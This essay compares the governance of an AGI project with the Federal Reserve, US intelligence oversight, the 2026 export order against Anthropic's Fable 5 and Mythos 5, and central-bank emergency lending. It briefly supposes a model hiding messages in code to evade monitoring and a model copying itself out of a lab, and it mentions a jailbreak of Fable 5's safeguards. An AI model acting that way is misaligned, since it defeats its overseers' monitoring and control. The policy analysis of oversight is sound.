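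OpenAI took two months to get from the first signs of a problem to a proper understanding of it, which gives some idea of how long an AGI project might need. A project that made 60 major decisions a year would make ten in that time. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would cover less than a quarter of it. The Fed makes more than ten decisions before it sees the full effect of a rate rise, but it can usually correct course, whereas an AGI project might already have used a flawed model to train the next one.

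Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company state in advance which tests it must complete, and which incidents it must investigate, before it takes the next step. If the work takes longer than expected, the next step would have to wait. The delay could be expensive, but it would give the project a reason to invest in faster and better checks.

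## Secrecy: how a board can answer for what it cannot publish

The Fed's critics in 2021 could work from the same figures as the Fed, but the board of a dominant AGI project would often rely on evidence it could not safely publish. The Fed once made a similar argument for keeping its own decisions secret, and it turned out to need far less secrecy than it had claimed. An AGI project would need more secrecy than the Fed, but its board could still publish a good deal about how it made decisions.

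### How the Fed became more open

Until 1994, the FOMC did not announce changes in interest rates. It sent instructions to its trading desk in New York, and investors tried to work out its decisions from the desk's trades in securities. The committee published the instructions only after its next meeting, when they were out of date.

In 1975 David Merrill, a law student, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the instructions sooner. The Fed argued that prompt publication would help large speculators, make markets overreact and raise the government's borrowing costs. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court, where the Fed won in 1981. Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, examined the Fed's defence in *Monetary Mystique* (1986) and found it inconclusive. The Fed said publication would help large speculators, for example, but secrecy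 also rewards investors who can afford to hire experts to guess what the Fed has done.

In February 1994 the Fed's rate-setting committee raised its interest rate and announced the rise the same day. It now publishes a statement after every meeting, minutes three weeks later and a full transcript after about five years. Bond prices did fall sharply in 1994, but the Fed's doubling of its interest rate within a year, from 3% to 6%, explains the fall better than the announcements do. The Fed never went back to leaving rate changes unannounced, although it still delays naming the banks that take its emergency loans. Officials who want to avoid criticism have a reason to exaggerate the harm from disclosure, and an AGI board would too.

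### What publication did to the meetings

From 1976, Fed staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. They also typed up transcripts and kept them, though most members thought the staff just recorded over the tapes. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress about the transcripts in October 1993, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Economists could then compare how members spoke before, when they expected their exact words to stay private, with how they spoke afterwards.

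In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member agreed with the interest rate Alan Greenspan proposed. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, when the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts. In an earlier paper, Meade had found that members disagreed with Greenspan in discussion about 30% of the time, while fewer than 10% of official votes were dissents. The published votes therefore hid most of the disagreement, and publishing the transcripts seems to have reduced how much of it members voiced in meetings. But Greenspan's reputation also grew during the 1990s, so members might have deferred to him more anyway.

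*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, addresses this problem by comparing new members with experienced ones. Newcomers have more to gain from impressing future readers, so publication should affect them most. Hansen and his colleagues used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings, from 1987 to 2006, into 40 topics. After 1993, newcomers seemed better prepared, covering more topics and citing more numbers when they discussed the economy. When they debated policy, however, they asked fewer questions and kept closer to Greenspan's topics.

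To compare these effects, Hansen and his colleagues measured how much each member's remarks influenced what others later discussed. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity. Influence on a discussion is only a rough sign of its quality, though, and it does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

The balance might be different on an AGI board, where a newcomer who kept quiet about a flaw in a model's containment might not get another chance to raise it. This is a reason to publish the board's votes and general reasoning but protect the people who raise doubts.

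### What an AGI project has to hide

The Fed deletes little from its transcripts, mostly confidential information about foreign officials and private firms. A speculator gains nothing from a five-year-old argument about interest rates. An AGI board's papers could be much more useful to adversaries. Suppose the board discusses a report that its monitoring system misses messages a model has hidden in computer code. A thief could use that report, and so could a later model that came across it in its training data. With a list of which employees can unlock the weights, spies would know whom to bribe. Even a result that sounds harmless, such as news that a training method works, could save a rival months of failed experiments.

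These secrets need protection for different lengths of time. A weakness in a safeguard is dangerous to publish until the project fixes it. A training method needs to stay secret until rivals find it themselves, and the arrangements for guarding the weights need to stay secret for as long as the project uses them. A single five-year delay would be too long for some of these secrets and too short for the rest. The project could instead tie publication to events, as software companies do when they describe a vulnerability after releasing a fix.

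### Secret decisions under public rules

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that some policies would fail if the government published them, but citizens cannot judge a policy they know nothing about. Part of his answer is that the public can debate and approve the rules for secrecy even when it cannot see the secrets. A city can decide openly whether its police may use unmarked cars, for example, without publishing the number plates.

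An AGI project could keep the content of a decision secret, including test results, descriptions of weaknesses and security details, but still tell the public that the board had made a decision, who made it and under which rule. A law could specify which kinds of information the board may withhold, for how long, and who reviews its decisions to withhold.

Rahul Sagar is less confident in such rules. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he points out that the officials who apply the rules can use them to hide misconduct. The legislators and judges who oversee these officials depend on them for information. And because this oversight also happens in secret, the public cannot tell whether the overseers are doing their job. Sagar concludes that in practice the public often has to rely on leaks, although leakers choose what to reveal and may have motives of their own. He would excuse a leak only under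 strict conditions, including clear evidence of wrongdoing and no disproportionate harm to public safety.

Revealing that a decision exists can also reveal too much, even if its content stays secret. If a project announced that its board had stopped a training run that morning, rivals would learn that it was in trouble, and thieves might guess that a valuable model was stored on its computers. For similar reasons, American intelligence agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. The project could reduce the problem by reporting decisions in batches, for example in a quarterly notice that the board had approved nine training runs and stopped two.

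### The record of US intelligence oversight

American intelligence agencies have worked under mostly secret oversight for half a century. In 1975 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed illegal spying on Americans and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees, which can examine classified material.

The executive branch can withhold information from these committees. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA's director not to inform Congress. The committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress that the National Security Agency was wiretapping without warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, complained in a 2003 letter to the vice president that he could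 not evaluate the programme because he could not consult staff or lawyers. Overseers of an AGI project would have the same problem if they had security clearances but no engineers to advise them.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a closed court, approved nearly 34,000 surveillance applications from 1979 to 2012 and rejected 11, though it often made the government revise an application before approving it. From 2006 it let the government collect Americans' phone records in bulk, after hearing only the government's side. It did not write an opinion explaining the legal argument until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the bulk collection. Congress then ended it and provided for outside lawyers to argue before the court in important cases. A closed court for AGI decisions would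 need such lawyers from the start.

Before Edward Snowden's leaks, Senator Ron Wyden knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so publicly.

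Inspectors inside an agency can find problems that distant overseers miss. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general wrote a critical report on the agency's interrogation of detainees while the programme was still running, but the programme continued for years. Evaluators inside an AI company would also struggle to stop the problems they found unless they could block a decision. The Senate committee later examined millions of pages of CIA records and published a summary in December 2014, more than a decade after the interrogations began. Publication that late can inform historians and future laws, but it is much too slow to correct an AGI board.

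This record may understate how well oversight works, since scandals become public and successful oversight often stays secret. Still, the public learned what was happening in the Iran and surveillance cases from the press and leaks, as Sagar would expect.

### A register of decisions

Wyden could not tell the public that the programme existed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision register that would prevent this kind of silence, because the organisation could classify the contents of a record but never its existence. The organisation would create a record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The organisation would later add what happened.

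An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary of who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone had challenged it, and the outcome. The organisation would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld from the summary. The summary would name anyone who had overruled a warning, but not the person who gave the warning. The research on the Fed supports keeping that person's name from the public, because committee members spoke up less once they knew outsiders would read their exact words.

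Rosenbacke and colleagues want the register to cover product releases and the choices that precede them, such as which tests a company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. They would also apply it to military and intelligence programmes that use frontier AI, and suggest that legislatures make funding depend on it. After a serious failure, a public review would determine whether the person responsible had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings. A reasonable decision would not count as misconduct just because it turned out badly.

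A company could start such a register without a new law, but the supervisor who would read the full records does not exist yet. Without one, outsiders would have to trust the company's summaries, and a company could add a challenge to the record afterwards to make the process look careful. Naming people could also make them choose whatever was easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

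Under the proposal, people would have known that a decision existed and which official was responsible for it, and Wyden could have asked about it openly. The public still would not have learned whether bulk collection of phone records was lawful or useful.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models while withholding most of its reasons. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told the government on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said that officials called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave Anthropic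 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat.

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

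Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department normally keeps such letters to individual companies private.

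Journalists obtained copies. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. The order relied on a 2018 export control law, and one expert said the department had never used that power before. But *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter seems to have named a danger without giving the facts behind it. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) reports another reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about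 the jailbreak and the order.

The government had a case for acting quickly and for keeping the jailbreak secret. Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities, and publishing a working jailbreak before the company had fixed it could have helped attackers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, had told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the law did not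 require other departments to review it.

Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, along with computing power to test them. At the start, an unnamed official had said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had done so or had settled for Anthropic's new safeguards.

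The table shows how the public learned the main facts and how good a reason the government had for keeping each one secret on 12 June.

| Question | How the public found out | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order? | News reports the same day | None |
| Which law did it use? | Reporters who saw the letter | Little or none |
| How did the jailbreak work? | Anthropic described it in outline | Strong until the company fixed it |
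| What did the government's evaluation find? | Kessler mentioned one in July but gave no findings | Strong for technical details, weaker for the conclusion |
| What would end the restrictions? | An unnamed official gave one condition | Weak |

Outsiders could criticise the procedure, but they had little basis for judging the danger. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. But Anthropic had run the tests and given her the report, and the government published no evidence of its own.

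Congress was not much better informed. Members of both parties said that nobody had told them about the order in advance, according to Politico reporting cited in Omni's *Anthropicbråk blåser liv i kongressens AI-debatt*. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence, and they asked whether rival models had the same abilities and who would decide when to restore access. They were willing to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so the need to keep the jailbreak secret was no reason to refuse them.

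*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) shows that five senators, including the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, were still asking in August about the standards and legal powers behind such restrictions. They asked for a public answer with a classified annex if necessary, which resembles the decision register's division between a decision's existence and its content.

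Under the register, the Commerce Department could have published a short entry on 12 June naming Lutnick, the two models and the law, and stating who had evaluated the risk, whether anyone had objected, and when the department would review the order. None of this would have helped an attacker. Judging whether the order was justified would still have required access to the evidence and the skill to test it. But the government would have had to record its reasons before it acted, and a supervisor could have compared them with the ones officials gave later.

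## Emergency lending: when central banks make secret decisions that cannot be repeated

Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw two models in June 2026, far less time than the Fed takes over an ordinary interest rate decision. But central banks also act as lenders of last resort, lending to financial firms when nobody else will, and they may have only a weekend to decide whether to lend. Officials have to rely on doubtful figures and a handful of earlier cases. They sometimes keep the loan secret, and if they let a firm collapse, they can't bring it back. Emergency lending therefore resembles an AGI board's hardest decisions more closely than setting interest rates does.

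### Illiquid or insolvent

Banks make long loans with money that their depositors can withdraw at any time. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and mortgages worth 90, and owes its depositors 95. It is solvent, because it owns more than it owes. Then a rumour spreads and depositors ask for 30. The bank needs another 20 by tomorrow, but buyers know it is desperate and will pay only 80% of what the mortgages are worth. It has to sell mortgages worth 25 to raise 20, and after losing 5 it owns no more than it owes. A central bank can prevent this by lending the 20 and taking mortgages as collateral, which it could sell if the bank failed to repay.

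If the mortgages were only worth 80 to begin with, the bank was already insolvent. A loan would then let the first depositors to withdraw get all their money back and leave the loss to everyone else, perhaps including taxpayers. The classic advice, which economists trace to Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), is to lend freely to sound firms against good collateral at a high interest rate. But in a panic, nobody is sure what the mortgages are worth.

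### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, ran out of cash in the week of 8 September 2008. Over the following weekend, Fed and Treasury officials tried to sell it to the British bank Barclays. British regulators would not approve the sale without a vote of Barclays' shareholders, which would have taken a month or two to organise. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that was also about to run out of cash.

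Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Fed to lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but the borrower had to provide security that satisfied the Reserve Bank making the loan. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, has said that Lehman had too little collateral for the loan it needed and that the Fed could therefore have saved it only by breaking the law. Officials say AIG, by contrast, had good collateral.

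Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this explanation in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016). He puts Lehman's assets and debts at about $570 billion each on realistic valuations. About $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. If every other lender had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion from the Fed, and it could have offered all $570 billion of its assets as collateral. Those assets could have lost a fifth of their value before the Fed lost any money. Ball thinks Lehman would have needed only about $88 billion to survive for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed programme accepted.

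He also finds the contrast with AIG unconvincing. AIG's collateral included shares in privately held insurance companies, whose value was so uncertain that it might have been less than the loan. AIG's eventual repayment does not show that the loan looked safe at the time.

In Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz are sceptical of Ball's argument. They doubt that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. Ball estimates that Lehman was between $2 billion short of solvency and $13 billion above it. He replies that the law in 2008 did not require a borrower to be solvent, only to provide security.

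Ball had evidence that investigators with subpoena powers had spent years collecting, while the officials had only a weekend to decide. But Fed staff had been studying Lehman's need for cash since March, and Ball found no sign in the records that anyone had checked whether its collateral was sufficient. When a congressional commission later asked Bernanke how large the shortfall was, he did not give a figure. This makes it hard to believe that officials refused the loan because of a legal judgment about collateral, though it doesn't prove that the loan would have been safe.

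Bernanke's explanation also changed. On 23 September 2008 he told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds". He first mentioned the collateral two weeks later. He has since written that he was deliberately vague at first because admitting that the Fed could not save Lehman might have spread the panic to other firms. That is a respectable reason, but outsiders had two explanations from the same official and no easy way to tell which was true.

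A court probably could not have settled the question either. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* quotes a participant in the debate who saw no obvious way for judges to review such loans and thought the law gave the Fed almost complete discretion. If so, the main limit on the Fed was its own lawyers' reading of the law. An AGI project would be in the same position if a statute allowed it to deploy only "adequately tested" systems and let the project decide what that meant.

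According to Ball, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made the main decision, although the law gave him no power over the Fed's lending. He took charge in New York that weekend, and Fed officials deferred to him. Critics had attacked him for earlier rescues, and he ruled out another because, he said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also thinks neither Paulson nor the Fed fully foresaw how much damage the bankruptcy would do.

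### The Bank of England's covert loans

In September 2007 the Bank of England agreed to lend to Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The news leaked, and customers queued for days to take out their savings. A year later two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), ran short of money, and this time the Bank kept its help secret.

HBOS began borrowing from the Bank of England on 1 October 2008 and RBS on 7 October, according to *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012). Their combined borrowing peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October, and HBOS made the last repayment on 16 January 2009. Most of the help was a swap. The Bank lent them Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt they could use to raise cash, and took mortgages and other loans as collateral. Unlike a cash loan, the swap did not appear in the Bank's weekly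 accounts. Many other banks were making similar swaps under a public scheme, so traders had no reason to be suspicious.

Alistair Darling, the chancellor (Britain's finance minister), authorised the loans. The Treasury also agreed to cover losses on any further lending from 14 October, an indemnity that the National Audit Office (2009) puts at £18 billion. The Bank itself still carried the risk on £50.9 billion of the peak amount. The table shows how slowly the news spread.

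| Date | Who learned of the loans |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | The chancellor and a committee of three of the Bank's non-executive directors |
| February 2009 | The Bank's external auditors |
| May 2009 | The audit committee of the Bank's board |
| 24 November 2009 | The rest of the board, Parliament and the public |

The other directors knew by November 2008 that the committee of three had met, but not that it had discussed HBOS and RBS. Nine non-executive directors left the board in May 2009, some of them probably without knowing about the loans. Several members of the committee that set interest rates did not know either. Plenderleith doubts that this affected their decisions, because the government announced a public rescue of the banks on the day of their first meeting after the lending began.

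The Bank said it had waited because it should reveal such support only when the news could no longer cause another panic, according to HousingWire. It considered disclosing the loans in September and October 2009 and decided against it both times. It announced them in November partly because the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, planned to publish a report covering them ten days later. Markets hardly reacted, which the Bank could take as proof that it had waited long enough and a critic could take as a sign that it had waited too long.

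By convention, a chancellor who needs to keep such an indemnity secret tells the chairs of two House of Commons committees in confidence. Darling told neither. Mortgage Solutions (2010) quotes the Public Accounts Committee's verdict that there was "no excuse for flouting Parliamentary procedure", and the Treasury's defence that the information had been exceptionally sensitive. UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010) reports that the Treasury Committee understood the need for secrecy but thought officials had been too quick to assume they had to tell the chairs in writing, when they could have spoken to them.

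Plenderleith concluded that the Bank had been right to keep the loans secret, and nobody he interviewed disagreed. But many of the interviewees had taken part in the events, the Bank's board had commissioned the review, and Plenderleith was a former executive director of the Bank. He thought it very probable that HBOS would have closed within days without the loans. He also found that the Bank had no regular procedure for deciding when to reveal them. If the Treasury has indemnified a secret loan, the chancellor and the governor of the Bank must now consider every three months whether to disclose it.

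The secrecy also kept information from people who needed it for their own decisions. In November 2008, Lloyds TSB's shareholders voted to take over HBOS without knowing about its emergency borrowing. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that the Lloyds directors should have told them, though he dismissed the shareholders' claim for damages. An AGI project that hid a serious incident could similarly mislead a government deciding whether to use the project's systems in hospitals or the armed forces.

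### New limits on emergency lending

Congress rewrote section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The new rules, which the Federal Reserve (2015) completed with a regulation, include these:

- The Fed may lend only through programmes that are open to a broad group of firms. At least five firms must be eligible, and the Fed may not design a programme to save particular firms, however many there are. It could not repeat the AIG loan today.
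- The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme before it starts and each time the Fed renews it.
- The Fed must tell two congressional committees who borrowed, how much and on what terms within seven days. If the Fed's chair asks for confidentiality, only the committees' leaders see the names and amounts.
- The public learns the details of each loan a year after the programme closes.

The Treasury had asked for the power of approval in its own draft bill, *Title XIII—Additional Improvements for Financial Crisis Management* (2009). Congress also replaced single-firm rescues with a procedure for winding up a large failing firm in an orderly way (Federal Reserve, 2015).

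Britain changed its system less. The chancellor had already authorised emergency loans under a 1997 agreement between the Treasury, the Bank and the financial regulator. The *Financial Services Act 2012* required the Treasury and the Bank to maintain a memorandum on how they would share responsibility in a crisis. Under the current version, HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025), the Bank proposes emergency loans and the Treasury decides whether to authorise them. If there is a serious threat to financial stability, the Treasury can also order the Bank to lend to a firm that the Bank considers insolvent. The Treasury then bears the losses. It must publish the order and any response from the Bank, or tell the two committee chairs immediately in confidence if the loan has to stay secret.

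The Treasury cannot use this power to set interest rates. British law therefore lets ministers direct the Bank of England in exceptional decisions but not in routine ones.

### Speed and the test of March 2020

Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who had run the New York Fed, all fought the 2008 crisis. In 2018 they argued that Congress had gone too far and taken away powers that had been critical in stopping the panic. A Treasury Secretary might hesitate, or a single firm might collapse and leave the government no option but to wind it up. The Congressional Research Service reports that when the House voted for further limits, Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, warned that they would "essentially repeal" the Fed's remaining power to act in a crisis. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) proposed new rules for lending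 to firms other than banks.

The pandemic tested part of this criticism. On 17 March 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the Fed announced one programme to buy short-term company debt and another to lend to securities dealers. It added a programme for money market funds the next day and three more on 23 March. The Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, approved them all. In 2008, when the Fed did not need approval, it announced its programme for short-term company debt three weeks after Lehman failed. The Fed saved time in 2020 by copying that programme, but the Treasury's approval does not seem to have caused much delay.

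Programmes that the Fed had to design from scratch took longer. Its Main Street programme for medium-sized businesses did not begin lending until July, and it lent about $17 billion of a possible $600 billion. Critics blamed the Treasury's reluctance to accept losses, though such loans were also hard to arrange. The Fed was more open than in 2008. Powell, its chair at the time, promised to publish the amounts borrowed, interest rates and costs for each programme well before the law required it (Federal Reserve, 2020).

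Mnuchin's power mattered more when the programmes were due to expire. In November 2020 he refused to extend several of them past the end of the year and asked the Fed to return unused money. The Fed said publicly that it wanted to keep them all. Mnuchin said they had served their purpose, while critics accused him of taking a useful tool away from the incoming Biden administration. Markets stayed calm, so the decision did little visible harm, but an official with a say over emergency powers can use that say for reasons other than the emergency.

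March 2020 was also a favourable test. The Fed and the Treasury agreed on what to do, and nobody blamed the borrowers for a crisis caused by a virus. Whole markets needed help, so the ban on rescuing a single firm was irrelevant. The Fed and the Treasury set up a lending programme for banks two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, but that did not test the ban either. The evidence suggests that ministers can approve a broad programme quickly when they want it. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a single firm needed rescuing, as AIG did, or if a minister disagreed with the central bank.

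### How far the lesson carries over

In both countries, lawmakers left interest rates to the central bank but gave ministers a formal say in rescues, which were exceptional and could cost the public a great deal. A chancellor is an elected politician, and a US Treasury Secretary serves an elected president. People who want to put an AGI board beyond the reach of politics therefore cannot cite central banking as a whole as a precedent, because governments kept or took a share of control over rescues, the decisions that most resemble the board's gravest ones.

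That share was not entirely new. Darling authorised the British loans, and Paulson, if Ball is right, effectively decided Lehman's fate without any legal power to do so. Politicians are likely to involve themselves in a decision of that size whether or not the law gives them a role. Dodd-Frank required the Treasury Secretary to formally approve a rescue, but not the refusal of one. A future Treasury Secretary could therefore still let a firm fail and leave the Fed to explain the decision.

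Ball's account also gives a reason for caution about political control. If Paulson let Lehman fail because he feared more criticism, political involvement was part of the problem, and Congress responded by giving his successors more control. The same fear could lead a minister to reject a safe AI system, or to approve a dangerous one because the public was eager for it.

The British rule has a clear trigger, which is that the Bank must involve the Treasury whenever there is a material risk to public money, whatever the amount. The risk of a loan can be measured in money, but there is no generally accepted way to do this for an AI system that might help someone build a weapon. A legislature would have to choose a different trigger, perhaps a tested capability or a type of decision such as military use. The project would then have a motive to argue that a particular case fell just short of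 it.

Delay is also usually more dangerous when rescuing a bank than when deploying an AI system. A bank that is running out of cash collapses if a minister doesn't answer in time, while an AGI system awaiting approval usually stays undeployed, which is safer unless a rival is close behind. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger for deployments than for bank rescues. It does not extend to emergency stops, because an engineer who sees a model copying itself out of the laboratory should be able to shut it down without waiting for a minister's approval.

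The parallel is weakest after a failure. Millions of people lost their jobs after Lehman collapsed, but Congress, the courts and the Fed kept working. Investigators could question the officials and read their emails, and Congress passed a new law less than two years later. If an AGI project lost control of a system more capable than its overseers, there might be no inquiry and no new law. A legislature would have to decide before the first emergency who shares in such decisions, without the kind of evidence that the failures of 2008 gave Congress and Parliament.

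## Whether board members can be protected from dismissal when national security is at stake

A law can specify who must approve a dangerous decision, but it achieves little if a president can dismiss anyone who refuses. By 1942 the Fed's governors had fourteen-year terms and the president could remove them only for cause, yet they spent most of the next decade holding down interest rates for the Treasury.

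### The wartime peg and the 1951 Accord

In April 1942, four months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Fed promised to keep the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills at 0.375%. It also kept the rate on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5%. The Treasury wanted this arrangement, called a peg, because the government was about to borrow heavily. Federal debt rose from about $50 billion in mid-1941 to about $260 billion four years later.

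A bond that pays $2.50 a year yields 2.5% if it sells for $100. If investors sell and the price falls to $90, a buyer earns almost 2.8%, and the government has to offer about the same yield on new bonds. The Fed prevented this by buying bonds whenever their price was about to fall. It paid with newly created money, so the amount of money in the economy depended on how many bonds investors wanted to sell. Price controls and rationing hid much of the effect on prices during the war. After the government lifted most of the controls in 1946, consumer prices rose by more than 17% in a year.

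The Fed's cap on bond rates outlasted World War II by more than five years. President Truman wanted to protect people who had bought war bonds, and when the Korean War began in June 1950, he also wanted to borrow cheaply to pay for it. Fed officials worried about inflation, which was rising fast again. On 31 January 1951, Truman called the whole FOMC to the White House, and his staff then announced that the Fed had promised to support the Treasury. Marriner Eccles, a governor, gave newspapers the Fed's own record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. Truman had declined to reappoint Eccles as chairman in 1948 but could not dismiss him as a governor.

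On 4 March 1951 the Treasury and the Fed announced the Accord, an agreement that let the Fed give up the peg. The Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, resigned within days. Truman replaced him with William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated for the Treasury, but Martin then defended the Fed's independence for almost 19 years.

Protection from dismissal helped Eccles in 1951 because he wanted to resist. It made little difference in 1942, when most Fed officials agreed that paying for the war came first. The country was at war both times, but in 1951 its survival was not in doubt, and the Fed had allies in Congress, such as Senator Paul Douglas. This history suggests that protection from dismissal can remain effective during a limited war but may matter little when officials themselves believe the country's survival is at stake.

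### When the product is a military asset

Low interest rates only helped the government pay for weapons, whereas an AGI system might design them or run a cyberattack. A government that feared a foreign rival would care about each of the board's decisions. Board members might well share its fears, especially if intelligence agencies briefed them and nobody outside could challenge the briefings. The board might then give way without the president threatening anyone, as the Federal Reserve did in 1942.

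The Fed was able to end the peg nine years later and bring inflation under control. A board that set aside its safety rules until the danger had passed might not get that chance, because a race to build AGI has no obvious end. If the project lost control of a system in the meantime, restoring the rules would not help.

A president could also sideline a board member without dismissing them, by having their security clearance revoked. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave the executive branch wide discretion over who may see classified information. The member would keep the seat and the salary but could no longer read the classified test results. Fed governors are much less exposed to this, because they can do most of their work with economic statistics and staff forecasts, which don't require a clearance.

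### Two rulings on 29 June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed him to remove commissioners only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the protection. Courts had at first applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly to multi-member boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

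On the same day, the court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions, and only he and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far to the general rule that the president may dismiss senior executive officers at will.

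Cook's term runs until 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her on social media of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies fraud. Less than half an hour after the accusation, Trump posted that she must resign. Five days later he tried to dismiss her, the first time a president had tried to fire a Fed governor.

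Explaining the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts left the exact meaning of cause open but said that it must meet a "substantial threshold". Whether it does depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Without such a threshold, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext for dismissal, and governors would know this when they voted. Roberts rejected the government's arguments that the president alone decides what counts as cause, or that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence is enough. He also rejected Cook's argument that only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it counts.

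Roberts also wrote that the Fed needs to appear independent as well as be independent. This fits the theory of time inconsistency. If people suspected that the president controlled the governors, they would expect higher inflation, even if no governor had changed a vote.

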